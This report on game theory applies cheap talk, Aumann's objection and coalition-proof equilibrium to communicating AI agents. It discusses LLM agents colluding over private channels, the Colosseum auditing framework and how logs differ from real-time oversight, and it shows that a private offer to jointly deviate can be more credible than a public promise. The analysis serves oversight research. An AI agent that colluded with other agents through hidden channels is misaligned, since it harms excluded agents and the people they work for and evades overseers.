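# When messages between AI agents are credible, and what they do to joint deviations

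## Agreements, messages and joint deviations

Software agents are programs that pursue a goal over several steps and choose their own actions. When several agents work on one task or trade in one market, they often exchange messages before they act. Two coding agents may settle who edits which file, or a buyer's agent may tell a seller's agent what it will pay. Shared standards now make such exchanges routine. One is Agent2Agent, an open standard that Google launched in April 2025 and donated to the Linux Foundation, and whose first stable version appeared in March 2026. Each agent publishes a description of what it can do, and other agents read it and delegate tasks without a human in between, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains.

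Messages can help a group of agents reach an agreement and keep it. They can also help some members arrange to deviate from it together, possibly at the expense of the rest. Game theorists have studied both uses for decades, mostly with human players in mind, and this section starts with their terms.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each participant gets depends on what all of them choose. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the standard definition: a finite set of agents, a finite set of actions for each agent, and a payoff function for each agent that assigns a number to every combination of actions. For example, two agents are playing a game if each must pick a file format for data they will exchange. Each agent's payoff might be 1 if the formats match and 0 if they do not. Saying that an agent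 "prefers" an outcome means only that its payoff is larger there.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If $u_i$ is the payoff of agent $i$, $a_i^*$ its choice and $a_{-i}^*$ the choices of everyone else, the condition is

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*)$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative $a_i$. Two agents that both write JSON files are in a Nash equilibrium, and so are two agents that both write CSV files.

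An outcome can meet the condition and still be worse for every agent than another outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would be better off if both cooperated.

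### Three agents and two actions

Later sections reuse the following example, which was made up for this report. Three agents each choose A or B at the same time. A could stand for keeping to a common schedule for a shared server, and B for switching to a rival schedule that works well only when exactly two agents use it.

| Agents choosing B | Payoff to each agent choosing A | Payoff to each agent choosing B |
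|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – |
| One | 2 | 4 |
| Two | 0 | 8 |
| Three | – | 3 |

All three agents choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone lowers its payoff from 6 to 4. All three choosing B is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone falls from 3 to 0. The mixed cases are not equilibria. If only one agent chooses B, it would do better by switching to A, and if two choose B, the agent on A would raise its payoff from 0 to 3 by joining them.

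All-A also depends on each agent being fairly confident that the others will choose A. Choosing B gives an agent 2 less than choosing A if both others choose A, but 6 more if one of them chooses B and 3 more if both do. If each of the others chooses B independently with probability $q$, the expected advantage of B is $-2(1-q)^2 + 12q(1-q) + 3q^2$, so an agent does better by choosing B once $q$ exceeds roughly 14 per cent.

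Now suppose two agents switch together from all-A to B. Each of their payoffs rises from 6 to 8, and the third agent's falls from 6 to 0. The test for a Nash equilibrium doesn't cover this move because it only checks deviations by one agent at a time. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, define a deviation by a coalition, meaning any group of players, as a plan for its members to coordinate their play differently from what the agreement prescribes. Here, a joint deviation means a deviation by a coalition of two or more players.

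Joint deviations can benefit the whole group. If the three agents are stuck at all-B, each gets 3. An agent that moves to A alone gets 0, and two that move together get 2 each. Only a move by all three makes them better off, with 6 each. At all-A, however, the same ability to change plans together lets two agents exploit the third.

A move that benefits every player may still harm people outside the game. In an example from *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), one of two competing firms proposes that both cut their output. If they both do, the firms split monopoly profits and their customers pay more. Collusion here means a joint deviation that benefits its members but harms other agents or the people they work for.

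*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing groups of language-model agents, turns the idea into a measurement. It compares the value of the objective the group is supposed to maximise in normal operation with its value after a coalition has deviated, and counts the coalition as collusive to degree $\Delta$ if the shortfall is at least $\Delta$. If the objective in the three-agent game is the sum of payoffs, all-A is worth 18 and the pair's move to B leaves 16, a shortfall of 2. But if only one of the pair had switched, perhaps by mistake, the sum would have been 8 and the shortfall 10, although nobody would have gained. The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to whether agents colluded. Nakamura and colleagues also consider actions alone insufficient evidence, and they have a language model judge the agents' conversations as well.

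### Messages that cost nothing

Most of what agents write to each other is cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and do not themselves change payoffs. For example, a coding agent that posts "I will write JSON" before starting work can still write CSV. Farrell and Rabin add that the listener cannot verify the message. Garrido-Merchán describes a cheap-talk channel in a learning system as an extra output that is included in the other agents' observations but not in any reward term.

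A cheap-talk message has no direct effect on payoffs, but a listener who acts on it changes them. Farrell and Rabin use this point to answer the sceptic who asks why anyone would tell the truth in cheap talk. A misinformed listener makes a worse choice, and where the two sides' interests overlap enough, that choice also hurts the speaker.

Talk can also fail completely. In a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and listeners ignore them, as when one agent posts random status words and the others skip the channel. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, because listeners learn nothing from random messages and a sender cannot influence agents that do not read. A babbling equilibrium therefore always exists alongside any more informative one.

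Some messages report private information, a fact that the sender knows and the receiver does not. Garrido-Merchán gives a minimal case. A sender sees which of two equally likely states the world is in, and a receiver must pick the action that fits. Both get 1 if the action fits and 0 otherwise. For example, a monitoring agent might know which of two servers has failed, while a repair agent must choose one to restart. Without messages, the receiver guesses, and each agent earns 0.5 on average. If the sender can send either of two symbols, and both agents agree on which state each symbol stands for, each earns 1.

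Other messages announce a plan, such as "I will choose A". The monitoring agent's report doesn't change whether the server has failed, but the sender of a plan still controls what it will do, and may decide differently once it expects the listener to believe it. When a message reports private information, the listener should consider whether the sender would want to be believed if the claim were true, and whether it would if the claim were false. Farrell and Rabin conclude that when a message announces a plan, the listener should also ask whether a sender who expects to be believed still has a reason to follow through. The next section covers the terms self-signalling and self-committing, which come from these questions.

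In the three-agent game everyone knows the payoffs, so only messages about plans matter. An agent would have private information if, for example, it alone knew whether the rival schedule yielded 8.

### Who reads a message, and when

Suppose agent 1 writes to agent 2, "Let us both choose B." How agent 3 can respond depends on the channel. On a public channel, every affected agent reads the message before acting, so agent 3 sees the proposal in time to reconsider its own choice. On a private channel, only some of the affected agents can read the message, and agent 3 may not be one of them. A log is a record that someone outside the exchange can read, usually after the agents have acted. If agent 3 can't read a private channel that is logged, it still chooses without knowing about the proposal, and an operator usually finds the proposal only after the payoffs are settled.

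*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) gives an example of a public channel. Four language-model agents played a stag hunt, a game in which a joint project succeeds only if everybody joins. In each round, the agents simultaneously broadcast one word each, read one another's words, and then chose "stag" or "hare". Each agent got 10 if all four chose stag. An agent that chose hare got 3 whatever the others chose, and an agent that chose stag got 0 if any other agent chose hare.

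El Mir and colleagues also restricted which messages each agent could read. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages. In a star, one central agent saw every message and the others saw only the central agent's. When the prompts disclosed these limits, all four agents chose stag in 5 per cent of rounds in the ring and in none in the star, compared with 70 per cent with full broadcast. When the prompts did not disclose the limits, all four chose stag in 100 per cent of rounds in the ring and with full broadcast, and in 80 per cent in the star.

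El Mir and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agents' reasoning about messages they could not see. That is plausible, but the undisclosed version also left the number of players out of the prompt, and cooperation rose even under full broadcast, where nothing was hidden. Part of the difference must therefore come from the prompt's wording. Although the experiment used models from 2024 and ran 20 five-round trials per condition, it is still a good reason to track what agents know about a channel as well as the messages it carries.

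Agents can have private channels alongside public ones. Nakamura and colleagues gave some agents a secret channel in addition to the public channel that all the agents shared. The researchers could also read the secret channel, so it was hidden only from the other agents.

The word "log" is used for records that differ in scope. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) applies it to any record generated in the use of an AI system, including prompts, responses, tool calls and timestamps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an activity log as a record of all of an agent's inputs and outputs, which investigators can consult after an incident. Many logs leave out what agents wrote to one another. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) uses "communication-level" only for logging that captures exchanges across agent or component boundaries, such as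 messages and delegated tasks, so a record of local tool calls alone does not qualify. An auditor with only the tool calls would see that two agents chose B but not how they arranged it.

Logging and supervision differ in timing. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act makes them separate duties for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires that a system be able to record events automatically, while Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system during use and, where appropriate, interrupt it. In practice the two can overlap, because automated scanners may read a log while the agents are still running. A scanner that can stop the agents before they act serves as oversight. The log is still not a public channel unless the affected agents can read it too.

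### Four views of what talk does

On the interest view, set out by Farrell and Rabin, a message deserves belief when the sender's own interests support it. The coalition view begins with Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston's *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (1987). They argue that when players can talk freely but cannot bind themselves, a Nash equilibrium is not enough for a lasting agreement, because a group may arrange a profitable joint deviation. Roughly, an agreement is coalition-proof if it survives such deviations. More recently, *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of language models in a multi-player conquest game, has described cheap talk as a way for coalitions to select among equilibria.

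The audience view comes from *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), which shows that the presence of a second listener can make a speaker's claim either more or less credible.

The training view starts from how an agent learned its behavior. Garrido-Merchán observes that game theorists treat an equilibrium as a consistency condition on rational play, which players may never reach, whereas reinforcement learning researchers treat it as a target for an algorithm. An agent trained by reward, or by imitation of human text, may not reach an equilibrium. People do not follow the theory closely either. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which human senders communicate more than the benchmarks predict, and receivers give biased messages too much weight or discount information too heavily. Researchers are still studying whether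 language models do the same.

The views differ on several questions that the three-agent game makes precise. Should an agent that reads "I will choose A" examine the sender's payoffs or the sender's training? Does communication that helps three agents settle on all-A also make it easier for two of them to deviate from it together? If two agents agree to deviate, will they follow through? Does it help the third agent if their conversation is public, or if someone reads a log of it the next day?

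## The view that a message is credible when the sender's interests support it

On the interest view, an agent that reads "I will choose A" should work out what the sender stands to gain. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to have dinner together. Their town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the station, and zero or less if they miss each other. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2."

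Roberto can now answer the three questions from the previous section. Susan wants him to believe her if she is going there, but not if she is going somewhere else, because he would go there and she would eat alone. Her message is therefore self-signalling, meaning that she wants him to believe it only if she intends to carry it out. If she thinks he believes her, she also has a reason to go, because she expects to find him there. This makes the message self-committing, meaning that she wants to carry it out if he believes it.

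Farrell and Rabin consider a message that passes both tests highly credible. If Susan and Roberto both know that listeners believe such messages, Susan can secure a payoff of 3 by naming any good restaurant. Talk also does better here than convention. The station may be the obvious meeting place for people who cannot speak to each other, but meeting there yields a payoff of only 1.

A babbling equilibrium exists here too, but Farrell and Rabin dismiss it. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. Under this "rich-language assumption", a listener may disbelieve a message but does not treat it as meaningless.

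In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both tests. The sender does better by defecting even if the listener believes the message, and it wants the listener to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself. Farrell and Rabin conclude that a credible message must be self-committing. According to Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, Farrell's earlier work held that being self-committing is also enough to make a message credible, and that players who can talk should therefore always be able to reach an equilibrium that is better for all of them.

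### Aumann's objection

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that self-commitment is not enough to make a message credible. His example is a stag hunt with two hunters. In the table, "cooperate" means hunting stag, "play safe" means hunting rabbits, and the sender's payoff comes first.

| | Listener cooperates | Listener plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sender cooperates | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
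| Sender plays safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunters cooperate and one where both play safe, and both hunters prefer the first. "I will cooperate" is self-committing, because a sender who expects the listener to cooperate gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by playing safe. But a sender who has already decided to play safe also wants the listener to cooperate, because it then gets 8 instead of 7, so it also says "I will cooperate". Since both kinds of sender send the same message, the listener learns nothing from it.

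The listener also needs a lot of confidence before cooperating is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that the sender cooperates. The listener expects $9p$ from cooperating and $8p + 7(1-p) = 7 + p$ from playing safe. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$9p \ge 7 + p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \ge \tfrac{7}{8}.$$

A message can raise $p$ only if senders who will cooperate are more likely to send it than senders who will not. To justify cooperating, a listener who starts at even odds would need the first group to be seven times as likely to send it. In Aumann's argument, both groups are equally likely to send it, so $p$ does not change.

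The sender who plays safe gains only 1 point by misleading the listener, so a mild dislike of lying might outweigh that gain. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) cites a model by Hurkens which predicts that even a very small aversion to lying would lead the players to the better equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that Aumann's argument has force, but they still suspect that talk would do a good deal to help the two hunters cooperate.

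The same dispute arises over collusion, as in the earlier example where a firm proposes to its competitor that both cut output. Suppose the firm adds that each will return to full competition if the other cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, this plan is an equilibrium, and the proposal is self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because a firm that means to cheat also profits for one period if its rival cuts back. Aumann's reasoning implies that the proposal should change nothing, so customers would have no reason to worry about it. Farrell and Rabin disagree. They note that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices and that experimental evidence generally supports the law's position. They add that the proposal would become self-signalling if the punishment left a cheating firm sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never colluded.

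### The two tests in formal terms

Baliga and Morris give both tests exact definitions for two players. Let $u_1(a_1, a_2)$ be the sender's payoff when it chooses $a_1$ and the listener chooses $a_2$, and let $b_2(a_1)$ be the listener's best response to $a_1$. An action $a_1$ is self-committing if

$$u_1(a_1, b_2(a_1)) > u_1(a_1', b_2(a_1))$$

for every other action $a_1'$ of the sender. This compares the sender's possible actions while holding the listener's reply fixed, and it amounts to saying that $a_1$ and the reply to it form a strict Nash equilibrium. A game is self-signalling for the sender if

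$$u_1(a_1, b_2(a_1)) > u_1(a_1, a_2)$$

for every action $a_1$ and every reply $a_2$ other than $b_2(a_1)$. Here the sender's action stays fixed and the listener's reply varies. Whatever the sender plans, it must want the listener to respond to the true plan. Aumann's game fails this condition when the sender plays safe. The listener's best response is then to play safe too, which gives the sender 7, but the sender would get 8 if the listener cooperated.

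The second condition fails in any game with positive spillovers, where each player always wants the other to choose a higher action. In Baliga and Morris's example of a bank, every depositor wants the others to leave their money in, even a depositor who is about to withdraw. The message "I am leaving my money in" is therefore never self-signalling, though it may well be self-committing.

They also show what happens when the listener is unsure of the sender's payoffs. Two firms each decide whether to invest in a new technology. Investing costs 90 and returns 100, but only if both firms invest. Each firm also receives a spillover $x$ if the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. Now suppose the sender's cost is 110 instead of 90 with probability 1/5, and only the sender knows its cost. A sender with a cost of 110 never invests. Without messages, the listener doesn't invest, because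 its expected gain from investing is at most $\tfrac{4}{5}(10) - \tfrac{1}{5}(90) = -10$.

If $x$ is $-1$, messages solve the problem. A high-cost sender loses 1 if the listener invests, so it has no reason to pretend its cost is low. In one equilibrium, the sender reports its cost honestly and both firms invest if that cost is low. If $x$ is $+1$, a high-cost sender gains from the listener's investment and would claim a low cost. Neither firm then invests in any equilibrium, with or without messages. Changing $x$ from $-1$ to $+1$ raises each low-cost firm's payoff from joint investment from 9 to 11 but prevents that investment.

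This result supports Aumann more firmly than the stag hunt does, because it follows from ordinary equilibrium analysis, without any special assumption about which messages listeners believe. It holds because the high-cost sender will not invest under any circumstances. The listener's trust cannot change what that sender does, so self-commitment does not protect the listener.

### Choosing before or after speaking

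In a 1988 paper that Charness quotes, Farrell finds Aumann's criticism compelling if the sender chooses its move before its message, but writes that "matters are rather unclear" if the message comes first.

A sender that has already decided to play safe is in the same position as the high-cost firm. It will play safe whatever the listener believes, and it says "I will cooperate" to get 8 instead of 7. If a sender speaks before deciding, and expects the listener to act on "I will cooperate", its best move is to cooperate. A listener who follows this reasoning has grounds to believe the message.

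But this reasoning holds only if the sender is confident that the message will work. If the sender sees only an even chance that the listener will cooperate, it expects 4.5 from cooperating and 7.5 from playing safe. It will still announce cooperation, in case the listener believes it, and then play safe. A listener who suspects these doubts should also play safe, which makes the doubts correct. Trust and distrust are both consistent, and the payoffs alone don't determine which the players will have.

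In *Believing When Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2020), the sender first chooses a "language", a way of dividing its possible actions into separate messages. In Aumann's game, for example, it can choose to say exactly which action it intends, or to say nothing informative. The sender then picks a message from this language, and both players act. A language is credible if there is an equilibrium in which every message in it would be true and the listener would believe it. Schlag and Vida assume that the listener believes the sender whenever the language is credible, and they study the equilibria that fit this assumption.

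If the sender speaks before it acts, the detailed language is credible in Aumann's game. A listener who believes "I will play safe" or "I will cooperate" does the same, and the sender then wants to do what it announced. Since the sender can always choose this language and announce cooperation, it can secure a payoff of 9, and every equilibrium of the kind Schlag and Vida study ends with both players cooperating. If the sender acts before it speaks, the detailed language is not credible, because a sender that has played safe would claim to have cooperated. Only the uninformative language is then credible, so talk does not help the players choose among the equilibria.

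This gives Farrell's distinction a precise form, but it does not refute Aumann's doubt that the listener has a reason to believe the message, because Schlag and Vida assume a listener who believes whatever could be true. Even with this assumption, talk about intentions sometimes fails. They construct a three-action game in which the two players rank all the outcomes identically, yet one of the sender's actions appears with positive probability in every equilibrium. The sender can never credibly say that it will avoid that action, so saying that it will take the action conveys nothing. Talk about a past action does help in that game, because the sender has no reason to lie about what it has done.

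### Experiments with two people

In three sets of experiments relevant to the dispute, pairs of people chose between a safe action and a cooperative one, and some could first send a message about their choice. The table shows the share of pairs in which both people cooperated.

| Experiment | Who sent a message | Safe player's payoff if the other cooperates / plays safe | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
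|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | 800 / 800 | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both players | 800 / 800 | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | Both players | 800 / 800 | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | Both players | 900 / 700 | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, message first | One player | 80 / 70 | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, action first | One player | 80 / 70 | 16% | 38% |

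The earliest results are in *Communication in Coordination Games*, by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992). Two players got 1,000 each if both cooperated, and a player who cooperated alone got nothing. The figures in the table, which Charness reports, cover the last 11 of 22 rounds. Messages clearly helped players cooperate, especially when both sent one. But the game doesn't test Aumann's objection, because a player who chose the safe action got 800 whatever the other did and so had nothing to gain from a false promise. The same is true of the stag hunt that El Mir and colleagues gave to language models, where choosing hare always yielded 3.

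*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports a direct test. At the University of Manchester, 160 people each played ten rounds, with a different opponent every round. In half of the sessions, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" and then saw each other's announcement before choosing. Some sessions used the game from Cooper and colleagues. Others used a game in which a player who played safe got 900 if the other cooperated and 700 if not, so a player who meant to play safe had a reason to promise cooperation.

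Without messages, people behaved much the same in both games and mostly settled on the safe action. With messages, they also made similar announcements in both games, and from the fourth round on about 88 per cent announced cooperation. When both players had announced cooperation, more than 96 per cent of them cooperated in the first game, but fewer than half did in the second. In the second game, messages also raised the share of pairs with mismatched choices from 27 to 47 per cent.

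This is the best evidence for Aumann's argument. The comparison is not quite clean, because players also need more confidence to cooperate in the second game. They must think the other player at least 87.5 per cent likely to cooperate, compared with 80 per cent in the first. Messages still raised the rate of cooperation in the second game by a statistically significant amount, although Aumann's argument implies they should have had no effect.

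Charness obtained the opposite result in Barcelona with one-way messages. In each of ten periods, he paired people at random, and one member of each pair marked a slip reading "I intend to play" A or B. Both players then chose. He used three versions of the stag hunt, all with Aumann's incentive to mislead. For cooperation to be the better choice, a player had to be at least 2/3 to 7/8 confident that the other would cooperate, depending on the version. Senders announced cooperation in 315 of 330 cases, and in 282 of those both players cooperated. The results were almost the same in all three versions.

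In one version, Aumann's own game with the payoffs multiplied by ten, 79 of the 89 senders who announced cooperation kept their word. That is 88.8 per cent, just above the 87.5 per cent needed to make trusting the message a better choice than playing safe.

To test whether people kept their word simply because they had put it in writing, Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips. Of 90 senders, 71 announced that they would cooperate, but only 7 of those 71 did. The listeners were not fooled, and only 6 of them cooperated. So people lied readily when a promise was not self-committing, which supports the part of the theory on which Farrell and Aumann agree.

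Charness then tested Farrell's point about timing. In another treatment, senders recorded their action before they wrote the message, and the listeners knew this. Senders still announced cooperation in 147 of 180 cases, but both players cooperated in only 68. Of the six groups, two settled almost entirely on cooperation, two settled almost entirely on playing safe, and two stayed mixed. On the most cautious statistical test, which treats each group as a single observation, the results differed from those with the message first but not from those without messages. Less cautious tests also showed a small difference from the results without messages.

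The messages in this treatment still carried some information. Of the 95 senders who had played safe, 32 said so, although they could have gained from a false claim. Among those who claimed to have cooperated, 57 per cent really had, compared with 47 per cent of all senders. But this was far too small an improvement for a listener to act on, since acting on the claim required more than 80 per cent confidence in this version. Aumann's conclusion therefore held fairly well when the action came first, even though some senders were more honest than he assumes. Charness notes that in theory there is no obvious reason for the order to matter, since the listener can't see the action either way. He suggests that putting the action first makes the sender's motive easier to notice.

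Messages worked much better in Barcelona than in Manchester, and the payoffs do not explain the difference. When Charness repeated the second Manchester game with one-way messages on paper, both players cooperated in 84 per cent of pairs. The number of senders may matter, since a player who both makes and receives a promise has more to think through, but two-way messages worked better than one-way messages in the game that Cooper and colleagues used. Paper may also seem more personal than a computer screen, and students in the two cities may have had different expectations of each other. Charness reaches no firm conclusion.

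With a single sender, the results favour Farrell's view when the sender speaks before acting and Aumann's when the sender has already acted. With two senders, the evidence leans towards Aumann's view, but it comes from a single set of experiments. Baliga and Morris read Charness's results as evidence that self-commitment is the key requirement when everyone knows the payoffs. That seems too strong, because most people in the Manchester sessions broke self-committing promises.

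### Applying the tests to three agents

In the three-agent game, suppose agent 1 announces "I will choose A" to both of the others. If they believe it and choose A, agent 1 gets 6 by keeping its word and 4 by switching to B, so the announcement is self-committing. If agent 1 instead plans to choose B, it gets 4 when the others both choose A and 3 when they both choose B, so it still prefers that they believe the announcement. The announcement is therefore not self-signalling, for the same reason as in Aumann's game.

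The agents also need a similar level of confidence. Each should choose A only if each of the others is at least about 86 per cent likely to do so, compared with 87.5 per cent in the stag hunt. Judging by the evidence from people, a promise to choose A could plausibly be enough, but with little room for error.

With more than two players, a listener also has to consider what everyone else will do. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, point out that when many players speak at once, one player's proposal is hardly credible if all the others have agreed on a different equilibrium. In their experiments, each member of a nine-person group sent a message before choosing one of seven effort levels. Messages helped the groups coordinate on the equilibrium that was best for everyone. People often did what they had announced, which fits the idea that their messages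 were self-committing. Members of a group did not always send the same message, and Blume and Ortmann suggest this may be because the game was risky and the messages were not self-signalling.

A single announcement does not solve this problem in the three-agent game. Even if agent 2 is certain that agent 1 will choose A, it must still guess what agent 3 will do. Agent 2 should choose A only if agent 3 is at least 75 per cent likely to do so.

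Agents 2 and 3 could also respond to agent 1's promise with the joint move to B described earlier, and neither would then want to switch back alone. The promise is therefore self-committing only if agent 1 expects the others to choose A. If it expects them to choose B, it would rather choose B itself and get 3. The two-player tests check whether the sender has a reason to keep its word, but here the sender must also consider what its listeners could agree to do together once they believe the promise.

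## The view that agents who can talk can also agree to break an agreement

The Nash condition does not rule out that agents 2 and 3 could respond to agent 1's promise by moving to B together. That matters little if agents cannot communicate, because two of them would then leave an agreement together only by chance. Agents that can talk can plan the move, so Bernheim and colleagues require a lasting agreement to meet a stronger condition, though it is difficult to decide how much stronger it should be.

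### Strong equilibrium

Robert Aumann proposed a very demanding condition in 1959. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their choices while everyone else's choices stay the same. Let $S$ be a coalition, $a_S$ a new set of choices for its members, and $a_{-S}^*$ the agreed choices of everyone outside it. The agreement $a^*$ is a strong equilibrium if there is no $S$ and no $a_S$ for which

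$$u_i(a_S, a_{-S}^*) > u_i(a^*) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S.$$

A coalition can have a single member, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. A coalition can also include every agent, so there can be no outcome that all agents prefer to a strong equilibrium.

Many games have no strong equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, and both agents would gain by switching to cooperation together. The three-agent game has no strong equilibrium either. All-A fails because two agents can gain by moving to B, and all-B fails because all three can gain by moving to A. In the one other Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses B with a probability of about 14 per cent and expects a payoff of about 4.9. This fails too, because two agents that both switched to B for certain would each expect about 7.3.

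Moreno and Wooders consider the condition too strong, because it counts joint deviations that the deviating agents would then abandon. Two prisoners who agreed to cooperate would each be tempted to defect. Without a way to bind themselves, they have no reason to expect the agreement to last, so it should not count against the original plan, in which both defect.

### Coalition-proof equilibrium

Bernheim and colleagues keep Aumann's idea but count only deviations that are self-enforcing. To decide which ones are, start with the smallest coalitions and work upwards:

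1. Any deviation by a single agent is self-enforcing, because it has no partner who could let it down.
2. A deviation by two agents is self-enforcing if neither of them could then gain by changing its own choice again.
3. A deviation by three agents is self-enforcing if no member could gain by a further change of its own, and no two members could both gain by a further joint change that passes step 2.
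4. For a larger coalition, apply the same check to every smaller coalition inside it.

An agreement is coalition-proof if no coalition, including the whole group, has a self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off. A deviation by a single agent always counts as self-enforcing, so a coalition-proof agreement is always a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof because the only joint deviation that would help both prisoners is mutual cooperation, which is not self-enforcing, since each prisoner would then gain by defecting.

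With two players, the self-enforcing plans are the Nash equilibria, so an equilibrium is coalition-proof if no other equilibrium is better for both players. In Aumann's stag hunt, only mutual cooperation meets this condition. This result agrees with Farrell's view of what talk achieves, but only because the coalition view assumes that a plan is available to the players if they would want to keep it. The coalition view doesn't address Aumann's question of why the listener should believe the sender.

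*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies the concept to firms that set their output, firms that try to keep a rival out of a market, and cooperation in games with a fixed last round. In each case, players may be free to discuss their plans but unable to sign a contract about them.

### The pair's offer in the three-agent game

To illustrate the definition, suppose three agents in a room agree on A, and agent 3 leaves with its choice fixed. Agents 1 and 2 then agree to switch to B. After agent 2 leaves, agent 1 could go back to A, but it would get 2 instead of 8. Agent 2 would also get 2 instead of 8 if it alone went back. Their plan is self-enforcing, so all-A is not coalition-proof.

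All-B is coalition-proof. No single agent gains by leaving it, and no two agents can both gain by leaving it together. All three would gain by moving to A, but that deviation fails step 3, because two of them could then return to B and get 8 each. The equilibrium in which the agents randomise fails in the same way. Because any pair is free to make a side deal, the only coalition-proof agreement pays each agent 3, half of what it would get if everyone kept to A.

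Such a deal starts with a message. If agent 3 stays at A, agents 1 and 2 face these choices, with agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 6, 6 | 2, 4 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 4, 2 | 8, 8 |

Suppose agent 1 privately tells agent 2, "I will choose B." The message is self-committing, because if agent 2 believes it and chooses B, agent 1 gets 8 from choosing B and 2 from choosing A. It is also self-signalling, because if agent 1 secretly planned to stay at A, it would want agent 2 to stay there too, for a payoff of 6 instead of 2. The public promise to choose A was self-committing but not self-signalling, so Aumann's objection applies to it but not to the private offer. In this game, the offer to break the agreement is therefore more credible than the promise to keep it.

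That result depends on the payoffs. If an agent on A gained whenever one other agent switched to B, it could benefit from persuading a partner to switch while staying on A itself. Its offer to switch together would then be as doubtful as a promise to hunt stag.

The offer doesn't need to be very convincing either. Let $r$ be the probability, in agent 1's view, that agent 2 chooses B, and let agent 3 be certain to choose A. Agent 1 expects $4(1-r) + 8r = 4 + 4r$ from B and $6(1-r) + 2r = 6 - 4r$ from A, so B is the better choice if

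$$4 + 4r > 6 - 4r, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

To stay at A, by contrast, an agent must be about 86 per cent confident in each of the other two, if it treats their choices as independent. Suppose agent 1 initially thinks agent 2 has a 10 per cent chance of choosing B. A message from agent 2 raises that to 25 per cent if agent 2 is three times as likely to send it when it means to choose B as when it doesn't. In the stag hunt, a listener starting at even odds needed this ratio to be seven to one.

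Doubts about agent 3 make the deviation easier still. If agent 3 has a 5 per cent chance of choosing B, the threshold for $r$ falls to about 21 per cent.

An agent that receives no offer also has reason to worry, because the other two may have made a deal without it. Suppose agent 3 assigns probability $d$ to the others having agreed on B, and otherwise expects both to stay at A. Choosing B lowers its payoff by 2 if there is no deal and raises it by 3 if there is one, so it should switch once $3d > 2(1-d)$, or $d > 40$ per cent. A private channel can therefore lead agents to abandon all-A even if nobody uses it, provided that each agent suspects the other two strongly enough. If agent 3 switches and the others have made a deal, all three get 3.

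### Matching with a partner against an outsider

In Bernheim and colleagues' definition, players who randomise do so independently, but agents that talk can do better. Moreno and Wooders give the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Both lose 2 if both enter, a firm that enters alone gains 1 while its rival loses 1, and both get 0 if neither enters. If each enters with probability 1/2, which is a Nash equilibrium, each expects to lose 1/2. Suppose instead that each first announces "enter" with probability 3/4. If the announcements differ, both firms follow them, and if they match, each enters with probability 1/2. The expected loss falls to 5/16, and neither firm gains by departing from this plan. The firms don't need a coin or a mediator, because they can use their random announcements to coordinate.

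Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, tested whether people use talk to agree to break an agreement. Three players, Blue, Red and White, each chose a circle or a square. If all three chose the same shape, Blue and Red earned $7.50 each and White earned nothing. Otherwise, White earned $15 and the other two earned nothing.

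Before choosing, the players had 15 minutes to exchange typed messages. Each player's screen had three windows, one for a private conversation with each of the two other players and one that the whole group could read. The players did not know who was in their group, and the experimenters monitored the messages so that nobody could reveal an identity and later reward or punish a partner. Each group played once, for 69 plays in all.

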